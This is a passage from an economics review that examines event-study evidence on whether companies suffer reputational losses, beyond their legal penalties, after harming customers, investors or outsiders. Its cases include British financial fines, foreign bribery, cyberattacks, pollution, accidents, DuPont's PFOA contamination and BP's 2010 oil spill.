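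If harming outsiders truly cost these firms 1% of their value, a study of 14 cases with this standard error would find a statistically significant fall only about one time in seven. If the true loss were 2.3%, the same as for firms that harmed customers or investors, the study would detect it only a little more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 1% loss would require about 120 cases, and a 0.5% loss would require about 480.

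The difference between the two groups needs its own test, because one average can be significant and the other insignificant even when they barely differ. Suppose two studies estimate losses of 2.2% and 1.6%, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The larger estimate is statistically significant and the smaller one isn't, but the 0.6-point difference between them is well within the range of chance. To conclude from Karpoff and Lott's result that fraud on trading partners damages a company's reputation and other offences don't, a reader needs to know whether the difference between the groups was significant.

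Armour and colleagues tested the difference and report that it is significant. In their simplest regression, wronging customers or investors adds 2.8 percentage points to the reputational loss, with a p-value of 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were really none.) But the standard errors implied by their separate results for each group give a p-value of roughly 0.09, perhaps because the two calculations treated the most extreme returns differently. They also mark a t-statistic of 1.65 as significant at the 5% level, which is correct only for a one-sided test, one that looks for falls and ignores possible rises.

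The gap also fell from 2.8 points to 1.5 (p = 0.034) when the researchers controlled for company size, the size of the payments, the period and whether the firm was a financial company. When they put back nearly all the cases they had discarded, firms that harmed customers or investors lost 1.32% and the others gained 0.12%, a gap of 1.44 points. The standard errors implied for those 80 cases are too large to tell the two averages apart.

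The evidence on customers and investors is stronger. Armour and colleagues also used a rank test, which checks whether falls outnumber and outweigh rises without letting a few enormous falls dominate the result. The result is highly significant for both the 26 firms and the larger sample, so a typical firm that wronged its customers or investors probably lost more value than it paid.

The evidence for zero loss after harm to outsiders is much weaker. Even if returns vary as little as the regression implies, the study could easily have missed a loss of about 1%. For a bank worth £19 billion, that is £190 million, more than a hundred times the average fine in that group. A loss that large would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to break the rules.

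### The offences behind the third-party result

There were only 14 third-party cases, and half of them were failures to report trades correctly. The FSA needed these reports to detect insider dealing and market manipulation, but no identifiable person was hurt when HSBC or Merrill Lynch sent them incorrectly. Even a customer who cared deeply about strangers might see no reason to change banks. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how customers would react to a company that poisoned or killed outsiders.

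A defender of the study could reply that, judging by the fines, the regulator did not treat the third-party offences as trivial. The median fine was £1.25 million for offences against third parties and about £325,000 for offences against customers or investors, and the FSA's rules based fines partly on seriousness. But those rules also took deterrence into account, and deterring a global bank takes a larger fine than deterring a small company.

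All 14 firms belonged to large financial groups. The 26 others included similar banks, but also a furniture retailer, a vehicle salvage company and three small firms from the junior stock market. News about one subsidiary's paperwork will hardly move the shares of a global bank, whoever the victim was. Armour and colleagues did find proportionally smaller losses at larger companies, though this result disappeared in some versions of the calculation. They also found larger losses after June 2007, which they attribute mainly to the three small firms. Their main finding holds when those three are excluded.

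Some classifications are also debatable. The FSA fined Toronto-Dominion Bank for control failures in one of its trading books and Nomura for control failures in how traders valued their positions, but the researchers counted the first as harm to the firm's own customers or investors and the second as harm to third parties. In another third-party case, a reinsurance company had arranged improper deals that gave a client tax benefits, so its customers might reasonably have thought it served them well. Moving one case would not overturn the result, but with only 14 cases each classification matters a lot.

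A better test would compare share-price reactions to the two kinds of fine within the same company, which would remove most differences in size and type of business. Five banking groups in the British sample (Credit Suisse, HBOS, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and UBS) received both kinds. Five pairs are far too few to give a reliable answer, but regulators have fined many large banks repeatedly since 2011, and researchers could add those cases if they can find clean announcement dates. That will be harder than before because British regulators now often announce investigations before they finish them.

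### Foreign bribery with and without false accounts

Another approach is to hold the type of offence constant and vary the victim. *Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2009) comes close to this. It covers 75 US enforcement actions against publicly traded companies for bribing foreign officials, from 1978 to August 2009. In most of these cases, prosecutors also charged the company with misreporting its finances, so the researchers could examine whether the bribery itself damaged the company or only the false accounts did. The paper is an incomplete first draft, and its numbers may have changed later.

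| | Bribery with accounting charges | Bribery alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return on the first day | −5.66% | −1.15% |
| Total over all announcements | −14.33% | −6.05% |
| Average government fine | $57.67 million | $4.28 million |
| Change in cost of equity | +3.52 points | negligible |

The cost of equity is the return shareholders require for holding a company's shares, so a change in it directly measures how one group of counterparties changed its terms. Investors demanded a much higher return from companies that had misreported their finances, and about the same return as before from companies that had only paid bribes. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that markets punish false accounts and largely ignore bribery.

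The groups are less distinct than the table suggests. Companies usually hide bribes by recording them as something else, which is an accounting offence in itself under US law. Prosecutors charged false books and records in 64 of the 75 cases but securities fraud in only 15. Many of the companies in the left-hand column may therefore have disguised their bribes without inflating their profits. They also paid fines more than 13 times as large as the other group's, which suggests their bribery was worse. If so, part of the larger fall could be a reaction to the bribes.

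The right-hand column also covers few companies. The draft's averages imply that only about 11 of the 75 faced no accounting charges. The difference in first-day returns is significant at the 5% level, but the averages for bribery alone are very imprecise.

Bribery was still costly in this study. Over all announcements, companies that had only paid bribes lost an average of 6.05% of their value, more than twice what the British firms lost for wronging customers or investors. Fines probably explain only part of that loss. The average fine of $4.28 million would equal 6.05% of the value of a company worth about $71 million, and more than half of the companies in the full sample were among the largest tenth of listed firms. Some of the rest may be profit that the companies could no longer earn without bribes, since 61 of the 75 had paid to win sales. Legal costs and fears of further cases could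 account for more.

It isn't obvious who the victim of a bribe is, either. When a company bribes an official to win a government contract, rival bidders, who are outsiders, lose work they might have won. But the bribe also harms the government, which is the company's customer, and taxpayers may pay too much for what they get. The official who chose the supplier profits from the bribe and has no wish to switch, so the counterparty theory gives no clear prediction until someone honest takes over the decision.

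### Cyberattacks with and without stolen data

Cyberattacks are easier to compare by victim, because some expose customers' records and others mainly disrupt the company. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices fell significantly after breaches involving confidential data but not after other security breaches. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found evidence of lost reputation in lower credit ratings or slower sales growth. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales after data breaches. The theory predicts these responses, since customers whose data have leaked have some reason to expect it to happen again.

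*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a recent preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not yet been peer reviewed, gives a more cautious estimate of the size of the effect. It uses news headlines about cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. The shares of affected companies fell by about 0.89% on average. With ordinary standard errors, this fall was highly significant, as earlier studies had generally found.

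Maréchal and colleagues then corrected two problems that make results look more certain than they are. Companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to resemble one another, and an attack on one can move the shares of others, so errors in their expected returns do not cancel as they would among unrelated firms. Share prices also vary more when such news breaks than in the quieter period researchers use to estimate normal variation. After both corrections, the estimated average fall for all incidents was still 0.89% but no longer statistically significant, so this is another case in which researchers cannot tell a small loss from none.

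The first of these problems probably affects the British results too. The 14 cases with outside victims all involved large financial groups, and two of the announcements came on the same day, 8 April 2010. They provide less independent information than 14 cases from unrelated companies would, so the true uncertainty may be even larger than the published standard error suggests.

Data breaches remained an exception. Companies that suffered them lost 1.3% on average, or about $1.9 billion each, and the effect was significant compared with other incidents. Breached companies in the health sector lost 5.2%, although that estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The larger loss is consistent with patients having a strong reason to care about leaks of their medical records and finding a hospital's database hard to inspect. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand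 payment, had no significant effect.

Part of the loss after a data breach is still a legal cost. Companies may have to notify and compensate the people affected and deal with regulators, and they face fewer such costs when an attack only shuts down their own computers. Share prices alone cannot separate these costs from lost trust. The falls in deposits and sales are better evidence that customers reacted, although an attack that interrupts service can also reduce sales for a time.

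These studies also don't measure harm to outsiders, the victims who matter most to the theory. The main victim of a ransomware attack is often the company itself, so the studies compare harm to customers with harm to the firm. They show that losing customers' data probably makes an attack more expensive. Credit bureaus would make a better test, because they hold records on millions of people who never chose to deal with them and cannot leave. If lenders kept buying credit reports on the same terms after a breach that exposed only those people, the counterparty theory would have passed a harder test than any in these studies.

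## Event studies of pollution, accidents and other harm to outsiders

Half of the British cases with outside victims were faulty trade reports, which harmed nobody in particular. Pollution is a better test of the counterparty theory because it can do outsiders real harm and is common enough for researchers to collect hundreds of cases.

### Fines and clean-up costs against the fall in the share price

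In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly examined 478 violations of environmental law by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. They found an average abnormal return of about −1.0% over the two days around the first newspaper report. The asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, which has the same title, puts the fall at 1.69% when the first report concerned an allegation and 1.58% when it concerned formal charges.

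Karpoff and colleagues could document the legal penalties in 148 cases. The average fine or damages award was $13.2 million, and the average bill for clean-up or compliance was $93.6 million (both in 2000 dollars). The penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while the average fall in share value was only 0.62%. Legal costs more than account for the loss, so the researchers concluded that legal penalties discipline polluters and that loss of reputation does very little.

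Oddly, though, shareholders lose much less than the company has to pay. An earlier version of the study, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), helps to explain why. It examined 283 cases up to 1991. In 143 of them, the first report in the *Wall Street Journal* was about a settlement, and the shares barely moved (+0.06%). Investors probably already knew about the dispute and had marked the shares down.

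The subtraction therefore takes the whole legal bill away from a fall in share value that includes only the unexpected part of that bill. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has to spend $30 million cleaning up an old dump, and investors have expected a $20 million bill for years. They learn of the other $10 million from the official order, and the shares fall by 1%. The scandal also drives away customers worth $5 million to the company, so the shares fall by 1.5% in all, or $15 million. A researcher who subtracts the full $30 million from that fall will get minus $15 million and conclude that the company's reputation did not suffer.

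Karpoff and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the cases that first came to light at settlement. Reputation then accounted for about 20.5% of the loss, although they could not distinguish this from zero. If the loss was about 1.6% of market value, the reputational part would be about 0.3%, or roughly $33 million for a company worth $10 billion.

The 1999 version also shows how imprecise these estimates are. Among the 35 allegations and charges for which Lott and colleagues knew the actual penalty, the average loss was 1.55% of market value and the average penalty was 1.70%. The difference has a t-statistic of 0.16, which implies a standard error of about 0.94 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval includes a reputational loss of up to 1.7% of market value, more than the entire 1.55% loss. If returns and penalties vary as much in other samples, a researcher would need more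 than 2,000 cases with known penalties to detect a reputational loss of 0.3% reliably.

The averages also differ by type of pollution, although the groups are tiny:

| Type of pollution | Cases | Fall in share value | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 7 | 3.22% | 1.96% |
| Surface water | 7 | 1.17% | 0.26% |
| Drinking water | 3 | 3.54% | 1.88% |
| Contaminated sites | 10 | 1.58% | 3.63% |
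| All cases with known penalties | 35 | 1.55% | 1.70% |

The table leaves out a few cases of mixed or other types. In the 17 air and water cases, companies lost an average of about 2.4% of their value and paid about 1.2%, so half of the loss is unexplained. The contaminated sites pull the overall average the other way. Many of them were old, such as the former chromium plant that New Jersey ordered PPG Industries to clean up in 1990, and investors are most likely to have expected the cost in advance in these cases. With so few cases, the split could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that the finding of no reputational loss depends partly on cases where the method is least reliable.

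Other errors work in the opposite direction. Lott and colleagues had no data on lawyers' fees or on the profit companies gave up by ending the polluting activity. They also counted only damages reported by 1991, which left out the $5.3 billion a jury awarded against Exxon in 1994 over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. If their penalty figures are too low, the true reputational loss is even smaller than the estimate. I don't expect these errors to cancel the first one exactly, and nobody has measured either well enough to know which is larger.

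### Why larger fines go with larger losses

In the 2005 data, companies that paid larger fines or damages also lost more market value. Karpoff and colleagues see this as further evidence that investors were pricing in the legal penalties. However, the losses did not track clean-up costs, which were on average seven times as large as the fines. If investors cared only about the legal bill, the losses should have tracked clean-up costs too.

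A fine may reflect how badly the company behaved, while a clean-up bill mostly reflects how much contaminated soil must be removed. If customers and lenders also react to bad behaviour, larger fines will go with larger reputational losses, and the correlation can't show whether the fine or the behaviour caused the loss. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that legal penalties affect reputational ones, because observers judge a wrongdoer's character partly by the penalty it expected. A company that dumps waste despite the threat of a ruinous fine seems more reckless than one that risks a small fine. On this view, raising fines could also raise the reputational penalty, even though researchers add the two together as if they were separate.

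Lott and colleagues conclude that polluters should face larger fines than fraudulent companies that do the same harm. They use Gary Becker's theory of punishment, in which the total penalty a company expects should equal the harm it does. Suppose a fraud and a chemical spill each do $100 million of harm. If the fraudulent company would lose $90 million because of how its customers and lenders react, a fine of $10 million is enough, but the polluter, with no such loss, needs a fine of $100 million. The US Sentencing Commission seems to have reasoned similarly. It left environmental crimes out of its 1991 guidelines for sentencing companies, and almost all the proposals it later considered would have set higher fines for environmental crimes than for other business crimes.

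They also mention that the average loss may have been small because the average violation did little harm. Their sample includes 35 product recalls, such as the 62,000 cars that American Motors recalled in 1984 for breaking clean-air rules. Even customers who cared about the environment might not have minded many of these cases. If so, we can infer little from the small average loss about how they would react to a serious poisoning.

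The sample also mixes deceit with accidents. Prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) false data about a toxic chemical it had released into a West Virginia river. Kerr-McGee's offence was a ruptured storage tank that released radioactive gas. If harm to outsiders is evidence about a company's managers, FMC's customers had more reason to worry than Kerr-McGee's. Lott and colleagues sorted their cases by the type of legal action, who brought it and what the company had polluted, but did not separate deceit from accidents. Anyone with their list of cases could compare the two.

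One of their comparisons suggests that a company can suffer from losing the trust of people who aren't its customers. Shares fell significantly more when a state or local agency brought the case than when the federal government did. One possible explanation is that a company whose neighbours distrust it may struggle to get permission for its next plant. Another is that local agencies impose costlier demands.

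### Later cases and the companies behind the average

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the results of the 2005 study and applied its method to more recent cases. In those cases, share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value. If investors were mainly pricing in the legal penalties, one would expect share-price losses to shrink as those penalties became relatively smaller.

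Wehrly also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the replication wasn't fully independent. But it added newer cases, which partly answers Mirova's objection that the original data end before social media and mainstream sustainable investing. Brady's undergraduate thesis on the same question, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2018), covered cases up to 2016. Brady suggested that share prices fell less because investors had started to pay attention to environmental responsibility and were less surprised by new violations. That is possible, but the shrinking legal bill is a simpler explanation.

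The data leave out polluters that have no share price. Wehrly and three student assistants searched major newspapers by hand, as he describes in *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*, a progress report on the newer data. They often found towns and cities among the polluters and had to drop them. The same limitation applies to privately owned companies.

Small average losses can also hide a few large ones, so a manager who looks only at the average will underestimate what the worst cases cost. The data behind *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* include 1,221 pollution lawsuits between 2003 and 2020. In 55 of them, the defendant was among the five largest companies in its industry and its abnormal return was −5% or worse. Some of those falls will have had other causes, and a large fall may only mean that investors expected a large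 bill.

### Oil companies and electricity suppliers

Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, studied 73 harmful environmental events between 1970 and 1992, all involving oil companies or electricity suppliers. To isolate the effect of ill will, they chose events that angered people without lowering the quality of the product or breaking any understanding with workers or suppliers. If customers punish companies for harming others, a company's market value should fall by more than the direct costs of the event. On average, Jones and Rubin found no significant loss beyond those costs.

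The oil companies provide a fairly hard test of the moral-preferences theory, because drivers can easily buy almost identical petrol elsewhere. The electricity suppliers provide a much weaker test. Most American households in that period could buy electricity only from the local monopoly, so a utility may have kept all its customers after a scandal only because they had no choice.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989 is a good example of the oil cases. Almost everyone had heard of it, and Exxon's customers could easily switch, so if they stayed, neither limited attention nor a lack of substitutes can explain it. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, reports that the share price fell about 6%, from $44.50 on the day of the spill to $41.75 in April, and recovered by June. Some drivers may have boycotted Exxon, but investors evidently did not expect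 a long boycott.

These are raw prices, however, with no adjustment for the market. Exxon still faced claims that would lead to the $5.3 billion award, and those claims should have kept the shares below their old price. Either investors expected Exxon to pay far less, or unrelated good news lifted the shares. Such news could also have hidden a loss of customers.

### Plane crashes and chemical explosions

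Accidents allow a comparison between victims who are customers and victims who are not. Most people who die in plane crashes are customers, and other customers can protect themselves by switching airlines. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *The Role of Market Forces in Promoting Air Travel Safety*, found that an airline's shares fell by 1.68% when it was at fault for a crash and did not fall significantly when it was not. The airline loses a plane and its passengers in both cases, so the difference suggests that investors reacted to what the crash revealed about the airline. Passengers learn much more about their own safety from a crash caused by a badly trained pilot than from one caused by a bird strike.

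The 1.68% fall still includes legal penalties and other direct costs, so the net fall must be smaller. An airline at fault faces larger claims and higher insurance premiums, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the fall to insurance.

Accidents at chemical plants mostly injure workers and neighbours. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost 1.3% of their value over two days, not much less than the airlines did. Under the counterparty theory, none of this loss should come from lost customers.

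The explosion figure is also a gross fall, and much of it could be physical damage to the company's own plant. But the loss grew with the harm to people. Each death was associated with a further loss of about $164 million, and a toxic release with about $1 billion. The sum per death is far more than courts usually award, which might suggest that investors expected outrage or stricter rules as well as damages. It could equally be that deadlier explosions destroy more equipment.

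Workers complicate the comparison because they are counterparties. A welder who learns that her plant is dangerous can quit, and the company may have to pay more to replace her. A researcher could compare explosions that killed only employees with those that killed only neighbours. If the theory is right, companies should show a larger net loss after the explosions that killed only employees, provided the researcher can also account for the destroyed equipment.

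The deadliest industrial accident in these data is the gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed thousands of people. Union Carbide's $350 million settlement makes up nearly half of all the fines and damages that Lott and colleagues recorded. They also recalculated their averages without the five most extreme penalties, which excluded Bhopal. That makes sense for estimating the cost of a typical violation, but those averages are a poor guide to how a market reacts when a company's accident kills thousands of people.

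### Evidence that investors punish harm to outsiders

Several studies seem to contradict the counterparty theory because they find that share prices fall after news of harm to the environment or to local communities. But most of them measure the gross fall, without subtracting the company's direct costs. Karpoff and colleagues also found a significant gross fall, so similar falls in other studies do not refute them. Evidence against the theory would have to show that the fall is larger than the direct costs, or that it occurs when there are hardly any direct costs.

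Flammer searched the *Wall Street Journal* for environmental news about listed American companies from 1980 to 2009. After 156 reports of harmful conduct, such as oil spills and releases of toxic waste, the companies' shares lost an average of 0.65% over two days. The average loss grew from 0.42% in the 1980s to 0.66% in the 1990s and 1.12% in the 2000s. She argues that environmental responsibility had become the norm, which made customers and business partners more willing to abandon companies that violated it.

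She did not subtract legal costs, so the larger falls could reflect larger expected legal costs. As evidence of growing pressure on companies, she cites a rise in the number of federal environmental laws and amendments from about 70 in the early 1980s to about 120 in the early 2000s, which also gave companies more ways to incur a penalty. The trend over the whole period is statistically significant, but her published figures imply only about 30 events in the last decade. The difference between the first and last decades would not be significant on its own.

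Flammer's trend is also hard to reconcile with the replication by Brady and colleagues, who found that falls became smaller. Brady and colleagues looked for violations, whereas Flammer included any harmful conduct that her keywords found, legal or not. One possible explanation is that reputation matters more when a company's conduct is harmful but legal. But there were so few events from the 2000s that a handful of unusual cases could also explain the difference.

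Flammer also found that companies with poor environmental records lost more after bad news and that companies with good records lost less. She interprets a good record as a kind of insurance, because people are more willing to treat the incident as an exception. The pattern might just as well reflect legal risk, since a company with many known problems has more sites to clean up and more regulators watching it. The test also covers only 47 events, and the result for good records is significant only at the 10% level.

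Her most interesting evidence against the theory is that shares rose by 0.84% on average after 117 reports of environmentally friendly conduct, such as a new recycling programme. Companies aren't fined for such conduct, so legal penalties can't directly explain the rise. Investors may have expected lower costs, friendlier regulators or more loyal customers. If they were right to expect more loyal customers, then buyers do care about harm to others, and it would be strange if they cared only when the news was good. However, companies choose when to announce such programmes, and may do so when business is going well.

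Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, found the opposite for good news. He studied share-price reactions to a broad range of events that affected a company's employees, customers, neighbours or environment. Investors reacted strongly and negatively to bad events, including those involving communities and the environment, and slightly negatively to good ones. These are again gross returns. The reaction was stronger when the news contained more legal and economic information, which fits the view that investors estimate costs. I think his study supports Karpoff and colleagues more than people who cite it against them usually acknowledge, though it shows that news about outsiders can cost shareholders money.

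The killing of activists is a harder case for the theory, because the victims were complete outsiders to the companies. Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky (2020), in *The Value of Names*, studied about twenty years of assassinations of people who had opposed mining projects. The shares of mining companies named in the coverage had large negative abnormal returns, and the median loss over ten days was more than $100 million.

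Nobody subtracted legal costs here either, but they were probably much smaller, because courts seldom hold a multinational responsible for an assassination in a remote mining district. The gross fall should therefore be fairly close to the net fall. The reaction was also strongest on days with little other news. If investors had only been estimating the cost of local unrest, other news should not have mattered much, since professional investors in mining companies would have heard about the killing anyway. The pattern fits Barnett's account, in which people punish companies only for what they notice.

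It is still unclear which counterparties investors expected to react. Lenders, large funds with ethical rules, and host governments, which can suspend a licence, seem more likely than buyers of the metal, who rarely know which mine it came from. An assassination is also evidence that local opposition is fierce enough to delay a project, which costs money even if nobody outside the district disapproves. A ten-day window also lets in more unrelated news than a two-day one. Even so, this is the best evidence in this group that harm to outsiders can cost a company far more than its legal bill. It involves deliberate killings, which few people could excuse as an ordinary part of production.

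### Customers who pay for the violation

Share prices measure what investors lose, but a company's customers may be the ones who pay. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) compares American power plants where the EPA found violations between 2001 and 2020 with nearby plants that had not broken the rules. After the EPA's findings, the offending plants cut their emissions, burned less coal and installed better pollution controls, so enforcement worked in that sense.

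In the companies' annual accounts, production costs rose by $139 million on average and revenue rose by $161 million, but neither operating income nor net income changed significantly. Electricity prices went up, and companies passed on more of the cost where regulators set prices, where there was little competition and where few independent producers operated. This is nearly the reverse of a reputational penalty, because the companies' counterparties ended up with worse terms.

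American price regulation makes this possible. A regulated utility can normally recover any prudent cost, plus a return on the capital it invests, and this includes the cost of a new scrubber if the regulator approves it. The customers can't switch supplier, so their avoidable exposure is zero, and their disapproval doesn't affect the company's sales. Regulators do not find violations at random, so it is hard to be sure that enforcement caused all of these changes. Foroughi and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this, including using the intensity of enforcement in the same county, and their main results held.

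Their findings also suggest that subtracting compliance costs from a fall in share value can hide a reputational loss. In 1981 regulators fined Ohio Edison $1.55 million for emissions from its coal-fired power plants, and the company agreed to spend an estimated $367 million on compliance, more than half of all the air pollution compliance costs that Lott and colleagues recorded. If the state let Ohio Edison charge its customers for the equipment, shareholders lost little of that money. Subtracting all $367 million from the fall in share value would then show no reputational loss, even if many people had stopped trusting the company. This may also help to explain why share prices tracked fines but not clean-up costs in the 2005 study, since a company would find it hard to pass a fine on to customers as a prudent expense.

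Utilities are an extreme case. A paint manufacturer with ten competitors could not raise its prices in the same way. Where customers have no alternative, a fine or a clean-up order may do little to deter the company, because customers pay most of the cost through higher prices. In the power sector, many of these customers also live close enough to breathe the emissions.

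## Three company cases: DuPont, BP and Volkswagen

For a few companies, researchers have internal documents or sales records that help show what executives expected when they decided to pollute, or what customers did afterwards. Averages over hundreds of violations don't show either. DuPont's pollution harmed people who lived near one of its plants. BP's 2010 oil spill harmed the Gulf coast, but not the drivers who filled up at BP stations. Volkswagen's emissions cheating harmed its own customers as well as everyone who breathed the exhaust.

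### DuPont: a penalty that came decades late

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. When residents sued over their drinking water, DuPont agreed to let an independent panel of scientists study PFOA's health effects. In 2012 the panel linked it to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

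In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use company documents from these lawsuits to work out whether the pollution was profitable. They focus on a meeting in May 1984. By then DuPont had known for years that PFOA was toxic to animals, and it had just detected the chemical in local tap water. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives carried on as before, and the company more than doubled production.

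Stopping the use of PFOA would have put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion in 1984. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. In 1984 money, that comes to $18.8 million if it ran forever, or about $15 million if it ran until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm at $369 million, counting only the six diseases among the 70,000 people with the most exposure. The incinerator would therefore have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm from polluting without one.

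Shareholders cared about the penalties, however, and not about the harm itself. In the standard economic model of deterrence, a company pollutes if

$$B > \pi\,(L + R)$$

where *B* is what it gains by polluting, *π* is the chance that it gets caught and punished, *L* is the legal penalty and *R* is the business it would lose. Here *B* is the $18.8 million saved by not burning the waste. For *L*, Shapira and Zingales add up what DuPont paid or committed itself to pay by 2017, about $1.14 billion, leaving out one settlement of unknown size. They discount each payment to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time, and get about $100 million. With *R* set to zero, polluting was the better choice for shareholders unless the chance of punishment was above 19%.

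The total is low mainly because DuPont paid decades after 1984. At a 9.8% discount rate, a dollar paid in 2005 was worth 14 cents in 1984, and a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents. The largest payment, a $670 million settlement in 2017, adds only about $31 million to the total. Shapira and Zingales write that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, but at their own rate it was worth about $46 million. Their total reaches $100 million because nearly half a billion dollars fell due in 2005. If DuPont had paid the whole $1.14 billion in 1994, the payment would have been worth about $450 million in 1984, and a 4% chance of punishment would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

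Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance was below 19%, because DuPont paid so much only as a result of several unlikely events. The residents' lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's staff did not yet realise that lawyers could search their personal emails. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent $70 million of the first settlement on a study of 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would occur only 6.25% of the time.

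This argument mixes up the chance of a penalty with its size. Without the emails or the study, DuPont might still have paid something, so the penalty it should have expected was higher than 6.25% of $100 million. Almost any chain of events also looks improbable afterwards, because nobody counts the other ways the truth might have come out. Polluting was plausibly profitable, but the calculation can't prove it.

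The documents also don't show that the executives reasoned this way. The memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that C8 (PFOA) was not a health hazard at low levels. Shapira and Zingales emphasize a remark that PFOA was the company's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. If the executives expected smaller penalties in 1984, polluting would have looked even more attractive to them.

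Assuming a 6.25% chance of punishment, the formula implies that the incinerator would have paid for itself only if the total penalty was about $300 million in 1984 money. Legal costs account for $100 million of that. DuPont would have had to expect to lose business worth the other $200 million, or about $1.4 billion in 2005 money, through damage to its reputation. Contaminated tap water in West Virginia did not threaten DuPont's Teflon customers, which were other businesses.

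### Why nothing stopped DuPont

Lawsuits came late partly because DuPont kept its knowledge to itself. One of its lawyers held workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1991, when company scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Regulators depended on the company for information too. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA did not regulate existing chemicals like PFOA unless it had evidence of a substantial risk, and it relied on manufacturers to report that evidence. When tests near the plant found levels above DuPont's own community safety limit of 1 part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150. It later hired two former senior EPA officials to handle its dealings with regulators.

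Concern for its reputation could not deter DuPont while its customers knew nothing about the pollution. Nobody outside the company became suspicious for about fifty years, until a farming family's cattle died beside a DuPont landfill. The family's neighbours then shunned them because DuPont was the biggest employer in the area, and local newspapers that depended on its advertising would not investigate. National newspapers covered the story only when lawsuits produced documents.

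By the time serious press coverage began in 2003, the managers who had made the decision had little to lose. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives named in the documents and found that only the former medical director had appeared in coverage of the scandal. Chad Holliday, who ran the company for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell.

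None of this shows whether DuPont's customers would have left if they had known everything. Shapira and Zingales have no estimate of lost trade and rely instead on the event studies that Karpoff has surveyed, so their case study is not independent support for the counterparty theory.

DuPont's treatment of its own workers supports the theory more directly. In 1981 its supplier 3M reported that PFOA had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont monitored seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of their babies had such defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not alert the community. At the 1984 meeting, executives heard that their employees' exposure was within the company's limits, but the memo records no equivalent assurance about the people drinking the water. Employees knew what they were handling and could quit. The neighbours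 did no business with DuPont and did not know they were drinking its chemicals. Legal duties towards employees may explain part of the difference, but under the theory we would expect a company to protect only its counterparties.

### BP: five months of cheaper petrol

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. As with the *Exxon Valdez*, drivers had heard about the spill and most could easily switch brands. The petrol at BP stations was as good as before, so any drivers who left BP could hardly have done so to protect themselves.

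Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, looked for such a loss in data from more than 5,000 stations in the eastern, midwestern and Gulf states. They compared BP stations with stations in postcode areas that had no BP station, before and after the spill. They measured prices net of wholesale cost. Their data on quantities covered only purchases made with a fuel card for company vehicles, and the drivers of those vehicles may care more or less about oil spills than other people do.

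In May 2010, the first full month of the spill, prices at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to other stations. American stations' average margin that year was about 16.3 cents a gallon, so BP stations lost about 18% of theirs. Over the five months until engineers sealed the well, prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents, and fuel-card sales were 4.2% lower. (The paper's abstract gives 4.2% as the first month's figure.) Sales would presumably have fallen further if BP stations had not become cheaper. If other drivers behaved like the card holders, the stations' gross profit on petrol was about 11% lower for those five months.

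Prices recovered by the end of 2010, although fuel-card sales stayed low. The drop in prices was largest just as Google searches for "oil spill" took off, and the drop in sales was largest in June, when searches peaked. This pattern fits Barnett's account of limited attention. The strict counterparty theory doesn't fit these results, because some drivers clearly reacted to harm that fell on others, but their reaction to one of the largest oil spills in history was mild and short.

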